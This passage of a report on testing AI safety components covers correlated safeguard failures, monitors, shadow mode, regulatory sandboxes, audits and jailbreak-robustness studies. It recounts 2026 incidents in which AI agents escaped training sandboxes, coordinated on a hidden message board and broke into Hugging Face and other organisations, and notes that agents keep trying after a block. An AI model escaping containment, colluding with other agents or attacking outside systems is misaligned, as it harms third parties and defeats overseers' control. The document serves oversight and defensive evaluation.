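Testers should also leave the agent running after the classifier blocks an action, because the agent may try another way. In July 2026, OpenAI tested a new monitor in a small set of environments where its long-running model had misbehaved during internal use. This time the monitor was connected and could pause the session. It caught considerably more misaligned actions than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged all those the monitor missed to be low severity. Since OpenAI chose environments with known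 misbehaviour, the test gives little idea of how often the monitor would interrupt legitimate work.

### Why layers do not simply multiply

The classifier will rarely be the only safeguard, and miss rates can be multiplied only when safeguards fail independently. If the classifier and the agent's refusal training each miss 10% of harmful cases, together they miss 1% if they are independent and 10% if they fail on the same cases. For two layers with the same miss rate *p*, the share that both miss is:

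*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the layers' misses. If *p* is 10% and *r* is 0.3, the result is 3.7%, almost four times the 1% for independent layers.

Misses tend to be correlated because some cases are hard for every layer. Suppose one harmful action in ten is well disguised, and each of two layers misses 82% of the disguised actions and 2% of the others. Each layer then misses 10% of harmful actions overall. Even if the layers are independent within each group, together they miss 67% of the disguised actions and 6.8% of all harmful actions. An attacker who has learned to disguise every action would get two-thirds of them through.

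To measure the overlap, testers need each layer's result on every case, including cases that another layer has already stopped. In a test of 1,000 harmful cases, each layer might miss 100. If the second layer catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed, the two look independent. If it catches only 40, 60 cases get past both, and the second layer is much less useful than its own miss rate suggests. Refusal training makes this harder to measure, because an agent that refuses produces no action for the classifier to check. Testers can write the harmful action themselves or take it from a version of the model without refusal training.

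Monitors that use different kinds of information may overlap less in what they miss. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitoring has three layers. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents go through the full transcript. Disguised behavior that fools a model reading text may not fool a probe, but testers must run the layers on the same cases to confirm this.

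Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to what they check. If two classifiers run on separate servers that are each down 1% of the time, both are down at the same time 0.01% of the time, provided the breakdowns are independent. If they share one such server, both are down 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues warn of the same problem with safeguards that share a sensor, a clock or a source of authority. Testers can look for these dependencies by switching off shared services one at a time and noting which safeguards stop working.

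Some safeguards work only if every step works. A monitor's alert is useless if nobody responds or the attempt to stop the system fails. If the alert, the response and the stop each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole safeguard works about 73% of the time.

OpenAI had a failure of this type in September 2026, when an agent in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and people were confused about whether to end it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. The monitor would have passed a test that covered only the monitor. To test the whole chain, a developer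 can plant a violation in a sandboxed run, without warning the people on duty, and measure how long the agent keeps running.

### When the sandboxes failed

The September agent was one of several AI systems that reached outside computers during training or testing in 2026. The most serious known case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a difficult test of how well models can exploit software flaws. The company had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package service inside OpenAI's network, and that service could reach the internet.

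OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the service |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings the service down, and the security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
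| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack on the message board over several days. According to OpenAI, they used the board to share discoveries and divide up the work. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

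Two boundaries failed, one meant to keep the agents off the internet and the other to keep them apart from each other. Both depended on the package service, which makes this a real example of correlated failure. Once one agent had found a way out, the others could read about it on the message board.

OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws in the service. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy". There is some support for his criticism. An OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw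 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

The test also made an escape more likely. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some looked for answers in outside systems. Testers can reduce this risk by removing tasks that may be impossible, or by giving credit to an agent that reports a problem and stops. OpenAI is now training its models to report problems and stop.

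The missing safeguards might have made a large difference. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

OpenAI has since changed both the boundary and the response to alerts. It wants to ensure that no single break-in can give an agent internet access. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The company runs them in restricted sandboxes inside virtual machines, on a cluster cut off from the internet, and continually has its strongest models try to break out. It also says that nobody should rely on sandboxing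 alone to contain such models.

The first improvements did not prevent the September escape, about two months after the break-in. This time the cause was a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Discussing the July case, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos had already told IT Brew that such tests belong in an environment with no internet connection. That would have closed the routes the agents used in both cases, though testers would have to bring in beforehand all the software the agents need.

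On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A configuration error is easier to prevent than an attack through unknown flaws, because a check before each run can find it.

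Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident. Other incidents involved the AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. OpenAI described those as separate from the Hugging Face case, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A developer that sends a component to an outside tester should therefore ask how the tester's sandbox works and who checks it.

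## Shadow running, limited release and regulatory sandboxes

The office agent's sandbox contains invented staff and emails that testers wrote. Real staff attach scanned invoices, switch languages mid-sentence and look for ways around anything that blocks them. Developers have to run the classifier on real inputs to learn how well it handles them, and they can restrict the consequences while they do.

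In shadow mode, the classifier evaluates live actions, but its outputs have no effect. In a limited release, its outputs take effect, but only for a small group of users. A regulatory sandbox can include either of these and adds supervision by a public authority.

| | Shadow mode | Limited release | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do verdicts take effect? | No | Yes, for a few users | Depends on the agreed plan |
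| What it can measure | False alarms, delay and reviewers' workload on live traffic | How people respond to being blocked | Whatever the plan covers |
| What it leaves open | Behaviour after a block, and most misses | Rare harms | Anything the plan omits |
| Who carries the risk | People whose data the component reads | The chosen users and anyone the agent affects | People involved in any live tests |

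### What shadow mode can count

In shadow mode, the agent's software sends the classifier a copy of each proposed action, carries on without waiting and stores the verdict. Reviewers later decide which alarms were right.

This shows the developer what share of alarms are correct, which it could only guess before. The chatbot classifier in the earlier example raised about 10,095 alarms in 10 million requests, of which 95 were correct. If reviewers checked 1,000 of those alarms at random, they would find about nine correct ones. The developer would then know, before the classifier had wrongly blocked anyone, that it needed a second check or a lower false alarm rate.

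Misses are much harder to count. The same classifier let through five harmful requests among almost 10 million unflagged ones, so a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of containing one. Reviewers can improve their chances of finding misses by concentrating on requests that scored just below the threshold or that another safeguard flagged. They will still overlook requests that every safeguard rates as harmless.

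Timing faults are also easy to overlook in shadow mode, because the agent doesn't wait for the classifier's verdict. A classifier that takes ten seconds causes no visible trouble there, but it would stall the agent once switched on. Testers should record response times and count late verdicts as failures.

### An observer in a working agent system

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a monitor was taken from offline tests through shadow mode and into use. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a system of AI agents that writes daily digests and analyses. The system's most troublesome failures looked like good work. In one case, it received an error page and turned it into a fluent analysis of a "platform crisis" that did not exist.

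Wu built an observer to catch such output. Five fixed rules check for signs such as error codes in the text or the same filler repeated three times. When a rule fires, a language model examines the document, and the software discards any quote the model gives as evidence if it doesn't appear word for word in the document. The observer can lower a quality score and alert a person, but it doesn't block anything.

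Offline, the rules caught all six known failures and raised no false alarms on four sound documents. Wu then disabled the observer's rule for catching each known failure, and each time the failure got through. This confirmed that the rules were what caught the failures, which was worth checking because the same system had once spent months running 67 checks that turned out to be executing empty text. The rules caught none of four failures of kinds they had not been designed for. With only four sound documents, a false alarm rate as high as 53% would still be consistent with the clean result.

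The first run on live output exposed a fault that the offline tests had missed. The rule against repeated filler fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources share, and would have done so every day. Wu fixed the rule the same day, before the registered shadow period began. The observer then raised no alarms for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026.

By the calculation behind the 3/*n* bound, the upper limit on the probability of a false alarm on any one day is:

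1 − 0.05^(1/26) ≈ 10.9%

The observer could therefore still raise a false alarm about every nine days. Bringing the limit below 1% would take 299 days without a false alarm. The days may not be independent, as the star ratings also show, because a single change in a source's layout could set off an alarm every day from then on.

Before reading the shadow data, Wu wrote down three conditions for switching the observer on. Every recurring false alarm had to be fixed, the observer had to cost almost nothing on quiet days, and it needed either one confirmed catch or a clean period. The last condition is too weak, because an observer whose rules had all stopped working would also have a clean period. Wu could have tested for this by planting a known failure in the live documents and checking that the observer flagged it.

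The observer went live on 25 July and raised no alarms in the 12 days that counted towards the study. Wu therefore reports its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined. But on 18 August, after the study period, Wu noticed two faults in a nightly summary that the observer had passed. The system had invented a credibility label and had promoted a social-media source to a more trusted class. Wu added a sixth rule that day.

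An outside replication would be valuable because Wu built the observer, ran it and judged the results, with an AI system helping to write the code and the paper. Wu says the rules for analysing the live period were ready before it began, but dates them to 31 July, six days after the observer went live. This probably made little difference, since there were no alarms to classify. Wu is frank in other respects, and lists ten silent failures of the observer itself.

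### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have more published experience with shadow mode, which they usually call a silent trial or silent deployment. A model makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions. Hospitals can also check predictions more easily than the developers of a chatbot classifier can, because a patient's later course often reveals whether the prediction was right, while a harmful request that nobody flagged may never be discovered.

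In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. In the original tests, its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, the AUROC fell to 0.50. The model labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed, so it missed no obstructions but raised a false alarm for every unobstructed kidney.

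The main cause of the model's poor performance was the image format. The model had learned from JPEG files, and the new images were PNG files. When the team saved the processed images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. The team had first suspected a change in the patient population, because patients in the trial were younger and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. Adjusting the model for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

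Kwong and colleagues had found the remedy by experimenting on the trial data, so the improved score on the same data was weak evidence that it worked. They retrained the model on the old and new images together and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys. The AUROC was about 0.91 and the miss rate was between 1% and 3%, depending on the version. The false alarm rate was still almost 50%, and the hospital would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

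A language classifier could fail in the same way if the live system encoded text differently or cut off long messages.

Some silent trials find fewer problems. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of medical AI after development, including one by Schinkel and colleagues in which a model's performance stayed stable while the clinical setting changed. The review describes silent evaluation as variable and not yet standardised, and cites a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found inconsistent terms and no formal guidance. Most of the direct evidence comes from wealthy countries, and much of it concerns radiology.

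The length of silent trials varies widely:

- An AI agent that looks for side effects of immune therapy in clinical notes ran silently for three months on 884 notes, according to *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*. It did worse than in tests on old records and agreed with human reviewers on the severity grade in 62% of the notes.
- A model that predicts how long heart patients will stay in a children's hospital ran for six months on 1,052 admissions. The team in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* compiled its results month by month.
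- A model that predicts missed MRI appointments ran for 13 months on 5,882 appointments. Its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61, which *From prediction to practice* attributes partly to changes in the kinds of appointments and the reasons recorded for them.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains that how long a shadow run needs to last depends on how often the outcome occurs and how far ahead the model predicts. Suppose two patients a week have the outcome and the team wants 50 such cases. The team needs to run the model on new patients for 25 weeks. If the outcome takes six months to appear, the team then has to wait another six months for the last results.

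*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British study of software that ranks chest X-rays by urgency. The team used the shadow results to help configure the software and included them in its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also calls for checks on separate groups of patients and stress tests on difficult images, such as those distorted by metal, before the next stage.

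### How people change when the verdicts count

When a component starts to block actions, people respond in ways that they can't in shadow mode, where it blocks nothing. In a limited release of the office agent's classifier, staff might split a forbidden task into smaller steps, ask a colleague with more permissions to do it, or stop using the agent. Someone who has to confirm every blocked action may start clicking "approve" without reading.

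*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends following a silent phase with a pilot that examines how alerts reach people, whether they understand them and why they override them. The reasons for overrides are particularly useful because they can show the developer which false alarms to fix. For example, 30 people might override the classifier because it blocks the same monthly report. If people give no reason, they may have stopped reading the warnings.

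These responses also distort the measurements. Suppose the chatbot classifier deters half of its attackers, so that 10 million requests now contain 50 harmful ones instead of 100. Its error rates stay the same, but the share of its alarms that are correct drops from 0.94% to 0.47%. A developer watching only this figure would think the classifier had become worse, when it had prevented harm. El Arab and colleagues describe research on the same effect in medicine, where a successful model can seem to deteriorate because doctors act on its warnings.

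A comparison group would solve this problem, and *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends random assignment where feasible. The developer could randomly assign some users to the new classifier and others to the old one, and keep each person in the same group throughout. If users moved between versions, someone blocked by the new classifier might succeed with the old one an hour later, which would contaminate both groups' results.

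When a limited release gives a new classifier to only some accounts, attackers can open several accounts and use whichever one has the weaker classifier. If the new classifier is better, its group may show fewer attacks simply because the attackers have moved to the other group. The developer should therefore look for linked accounts and compare the total number of attacks before and after the release, in addition to comparing the two groups.

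### Rules for widening or reversing a limited release

The size of the first group depends on the smallest problem the developer wants to detect. Suppose the old classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests, and the developer wants to know whether the new one blocks twice as many. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 + 0.002) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500 requests

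This calculation treats the requests as independent, but a single chemist whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones may account for many false alarms. If each user sends *m* requests and *r* is the correlation between errors on the same user's requests, the required number of requests grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 50 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 5.9, so each group needs about 139,000 requests, or roughly 2,800 users.

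A release of this size still provides almost no evidence about misses. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the new classifier's group will send only one or two harmful requests. The developer has to establish the miss rate in earlier tests and should not count a release without incidents as further evidence for that rate.

The developer also needs to decide in advance what will happen after each kind of result. The rules for the chatbot classifier might look like this:

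| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| A confirmed severe miss that the old classifier would have stopped | Return to the old classifier at once |
| The new classifier stops responding or receives incomplete input | Switch to the old classifier automatically |
| More than 15 false alarms in a day's 10,000 requests | Stop adding users and investigate |
| The planned number of requests, with the upper bound below the pass mark | Move to a larger group |
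| The planned number of requests, without a clear result | Keep the group as it is |

The first three rules apply every day, but the developer applies the last two only at planned checkpoints, because each extra check would add another chance of passing by luck. Checking daily for reasons to stop does less harm, since the result is an occasional unnecessary pause.

Pausing whenever a classifier raises more than 15 false alarms in a day will cause some unnecessary pauses. A classifier with a false alarm rate of exactly 0.1% will raise 10 a day on average. If errors are independent, it will exceed 15 on about 5% of days, so there is a 39% chance of at least one unnecessary pause in ten days. If the rate is really 0.2%, the rule has an 84% chance of triggering on the first day. The rule seems worthwhile if a pause lasts an afternoon, but not if every pause means weeks of meetings.

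Returning to the earlier version needs to be rehearsed. Wu planned to be able to switch the observer back to shadow mode by changing one setting. A check before launch showed that the program never loaded the file containing that setting, so changing it could neither take the observer live nor return it to shadow mode. Wu fixed this, but a different fault appeared on the first live day. The reports stated that the observer's verdicts affected the quality scores, but the scores were computed without them, so anyone who read only that label would have thought the change had worked.

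A rehearsal should therefore test what the system does. Testers can pick a harmless request that only the new classifier blocks, send it before and after switching back to the old one, and confirm that it is no longer blocked. They should also time the switch under full load and have the people on duty carry it out, since they will have to do it in an emergency.

Returning to the old version doesn't undo what the new one has done. Closed accounts stay closed until somebody reopens them, and an agent may already have sent an email that the old classifier would have blocked. Rolling back also restores the old version's faults. If the developer replaced that version because attackers had found a way past it, switching off the affected feature may be safer. The developer needs to choose between these responses before the release, when it has time to think.

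### Regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises some of this testing. Articles 57 and 58 of the EU AI Act set out how these sandboxes work. Article 59 conditionally allows participants to reuse personal data for certain systems in the public interest, and Article 60 covers live tests outside a sandbox.

According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, the Act's sandboxes are voluntary and, unlike many others, do not relax the rules for participants. The main attraction is guidance from the authority that will later enforce the law. Article 57, in the original wording reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also rules out administrative fines under the Act for participants who follow that guidance, though they remain liable for damage to other people.

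The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 58* and the European Commission's draft of the detailed rules suggest the following procedure:

1. The provider applies, and the authority tells it the decision within three months. Small firms take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs.
2. The provider and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods.
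3. The provider develops and tests the system under supervision. If the authority is considering tests in real-world conditions, the two sides have to agree specifically on the terms and safeguards.
4. At the end, the authority issues a written proof of participation and an exit report. The German regulator's page, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, says the report details the activities, the results and what the participants learned.

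The European Commission's draft sandbox rules would admit only AI systems that are not yet on the market or are being significantly modified, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*. A company that wanted to test a new classifier in an existing chatbot would have to show that the change was significant. The draft also covers the suspension of projects and requires public annual reports, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission consulted on the draft in December 2025 but had not adopted it by April 2026, so the final rules may differ.

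The exit report has limited legal weight. Under the draft, neither it nor the written proof counts as a declaration of conformity, which is a provider's statement that its system meets the Act's requirements. The Act's 2024 text requires market surveillance authorities and assessment bodies to take both documents positively into account, to speed up their own assessment. A good report may therefore save a provider time, but the provider must still go through the assessment.

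Under the 2024 text of Article 60, the market surveillance authority must approve a provider's plan before a high-risk system is tested live outside a sandbox. The article normally limits a test to six months, with a possible six-month extension, and requires that the system's decisions can be effectively reversed and disregarded. A provider without a rehearsed rollback procedure would struggle to meet that last condition. Amended provisions on real-world testing began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*.

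### Which sandboxes exist

The Act originally required every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox operating by 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the deadline by a year.

Few countries would have met the original date. In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting one up, four had announced plans to do so and sixteen had communicated no plans. The figures are from the European Parliament's research service, as cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). They are more than a year old, and other sandboxes may have opened since.

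The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, to set up an EU-wide sandbox. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, on ai-act-law.eu, limits it to systems covered by Article 75(1), which broadly means systems a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It could therefore be the natural place to test a large developer's chatbot and its safeguards. The European Parliament says small and medium-sized firms will have priority. Before the Omnibus passed, the law firm CMS expected this sandbox to operate from 2028.

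### Why taking part is not technical validation

This procedure sets no pass mark for a safety component. The provider and the authority choose the objectives and methods together, and they may spend the time on documentation or on working out whether the system counts as high-risk. Those are legitimate uses of a sandbox, but they do not measure the component's miss rate.

Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems, according to Shaping Tomorrow. That figure measures only activity, so a buyer would need the test results to learn how many harmful cases each system faced and how many it missed.

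Older sandboxes for financial technology have produced little evidence of this kind either. The British Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016, and regulators around the world copied it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* cites studies that link such sandboxes to increased investment, while the findings on competition are mixed and research on their effectiveness is scarce. Neither investment nor competition shows that a participant's product is safe.

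The quality of supervision may also vary. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some national authorities may have more resources than others, and that providers might choose a less stringent sandbox. Yet Article 58 requires participation to have the same legal effects throughout the Union. Suppose one provider's plan tests a classifier on 3,000 harmful requests against a pass mark fixed in advance, while another's consists of legal advice and a demonstration. Both providers can receive written proof that carries the same legal weight, and only the details in their exit reports would show which classifier had been tested.

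## How outside auditors test a safety component

A provider can leave a regulatory sandbox with official proof of participation without anyone having measured its safety component's miss rate. A hospital that has to rely on the component would want someone outside the developer to have tested it. But "independently audited" could mean that outsiders spent weeks attacking a classifier, or that they read the developer's report and found its reasoning sound.

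### Three activities called an audit

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described how its members use outside assessors. Some assessors apply their own methods to a system. Others check the developer's work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its documents. People call all three approaches audits, but they need different inputs and find different faults.

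| Activity | What the auditor needs | What the auditor produces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the component afresh | The component as deployed, a claim to test, the auditor's own cases and attacks | New error rates, a list of failures and the effort each one took | Failures beyond the auditor's skill or imagination |
| Reproducing the developer's tests | A near-identical version, the same test cases, settings and scoring rules | A second set of figures for the same tests | Anything the original tests left out |
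| Reviewing evidence and procedures | Test designs, results, pass marks and the argument for release | A judgment on whether the evidence supports the claim | Faults in the running system |

A developer might report that its classifier missed 30 of 1,000 harmful requests. An auditor who reruns the test might count 80 misses, because the developer's scoring program had recorded 50 crashed runs as blocked requests. An auditor who reviews the test might notice that all 1,000 requests are in English, although a third of the users write in other languages. An auditor who creates a new test could write requests in those languages and find that the classifier misses 40% of them.

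Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor and the developer should agree beforehand how large a difference counts as a failure to reproduce a result. According to the Forum, assessors usually rerun only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It adds that reviews of test methods are most useful early, while the developer can still change the design.

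### What each level of access can support

An auditor's conclusions also depend on what the developer lets the auditor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access lets auditors examine the whole model, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the system, such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

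The table adapts this to a safety component.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | Send requests and read the replies | Testers with a stated amount of time and skill did not get harmful answers |
| The component's scores and an off switch | See its verdict on every request, and compare results with and without it | The component has a certain miss rate and false alarm rate |
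| Its internals and training data | Calculate which changes to a request would lower its score, and check whether test cases were in the training data | The component withstands stronger attacks than the public can mount, and its scores don't come from memorised cases |
| Logs and staff | Trace past alerts and interview the people on duty | The component was running, and people acted on its alerts |

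Casper and colleagues point out that auditors with black-box access can't study a system's filters separately. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests to a chatbot filtered by a classifier and gets ten harmful answers. The auditor can't tell whether the classifier blocked many harmful answers or hardly any. If switching it off raises the number to 100, the classifier stops 90% of the harmful answers that the model would otherwise give. The auditor still doesn't know how the classifier would have judged the 900 requests that the model refused, and needs its scores to find out. This will matter if the next version of the model refuses less often.

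A failed attack is stronger evidence of the classifier's strength when the auditor had access to its internals, because the auditor could calculate how to lower its score instead of working by trial and error. But a successful attack that used this access doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same.

Auditors who read logs and interview staff can find faults that no number of queries would reveal. During the September 2026 escape at OpenAI, for example, the automatic stop failed even though the monitor worked.

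The 2024 paper *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries provide concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Auditors with only documents and training data would have to guess how the component behaves. Casper and colleagues also find queries useful, but not sufficient. They warn that a developer who knows the auditor's queries can correct the system's behaviour on those queries without fixing the underlying flaw.

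*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standard access levels, AL1 to AL3. The levels are designed for testing whole models, but they also cover safety components. At the lowest level, the developer names its safeguards. The next level adds thresholds and measured error rates, and the highest includes direct access to the classifiers and the data used for refusal training.

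Researchers define levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count the ability to switch off a classifier as black-box access, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not to the model's internals. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could see and do, because a label such as "grey-box" is ambiguous on its own.

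Developers have a reason to restrict auditors' access, because leaked audit notes on a classifier's weaknesses would help attackers. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like through an interface that prevents them from copying the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that access currently depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to queries.

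Auditors are also often short of time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. In that time, testers can run their existing tools, but they can rarely build new tests or repeat ones that failed.

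### Measuring robustness by effort

For a component that faces attackers, the most useful result is often how much work it takes to get past it. Measuring this requires four things:

1. **Target tasks.** Testers receive a fixed set of harmful questions and try to get them answered.
2. **A baseline.** The same questions go to a version of the model without safeguards. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a vague answer means that the safeguard worked or that the model didn't know.
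3. **Graded answers.** A grader awards points for specific pieces of information and compares the total with the baseline.
4. **A record of effort.** This can be hours, attempts or money, and it has to include the work of testers who failed.

Leaving out the testers who fail to get past a safeguard can make it look much weaker than it is. Suppose ten testers each have up to 40 hours. Two succeed, after 10 and 30 hours, and the other eight use all their time without success. The average time to success is 20 hours, but the ten testers worked 360 hours in total, or 180 hours per success.

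Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the questions in a field. One answer would be of limited use to someone without scientific training, who would need help with many steps of a weapons project.

A measurement of the effort needed to jailbreak a model applies only to the kind of harm tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, a speaker from the AI Security Institute's red team says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. For certain kinds of request, the institute also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

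### Anthropic's first classifier test

Anthropic has published two large studies of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), tested a Claude model protected by one classifier for requests and another for replies. The researchers invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part.

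The attackers had to get answers to ten questions, and an answer counted if it scored at least half the points of an average answer from the unprotected model. None of their 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report succeeded on more than five.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or only about 26 hours for each of the 183 active participants. In Anthropic's later tests of a similar two-classifier system, the attackers who found jailbreaks for all the questions reported needing 27 hours on average. Some participants in the first test may therefore have stopped too early, and many people working for 26 hours each are a poor substitute for one person working for months.

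This first system was also unusable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the human attackers never tried to break this version, so the study doesn't show that any one system could both withstand thousands of hours of human attack and refuse few legitimate requests.

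The study is one of the few to measure components separately. The researchers ran the same random sample of the attackers' prompts with different safeguards in place.

| Safeguards | Share of attack prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and request classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers reduced successful attacks by a factor of 28, while refusal training barely helped. The success rate without safeguards was low, probably because attackers had disguised their questions so heavily that even an unprotected model often failed to address what they were really asking. The 0.5% rate is also per prompt, and an attacker can send hundreds of prompts.

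Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading, some with very long answers that earned points even though much of the content was tangential. An apparent universal jailbreak in another report was caused by a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged a reply. A review of the design documents or a test of the classifier alone would probably have missed this fault.

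### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later versions. The final one begins with a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity during each conversation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the scores from both. The researchers count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, and each of those answers scores at least half as high as the unprotected model's.

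| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

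Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one successful attack took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions. Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in shadow mode on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Since almost all live requests are legitimate, the refusal rate is close to the false alarm rate.

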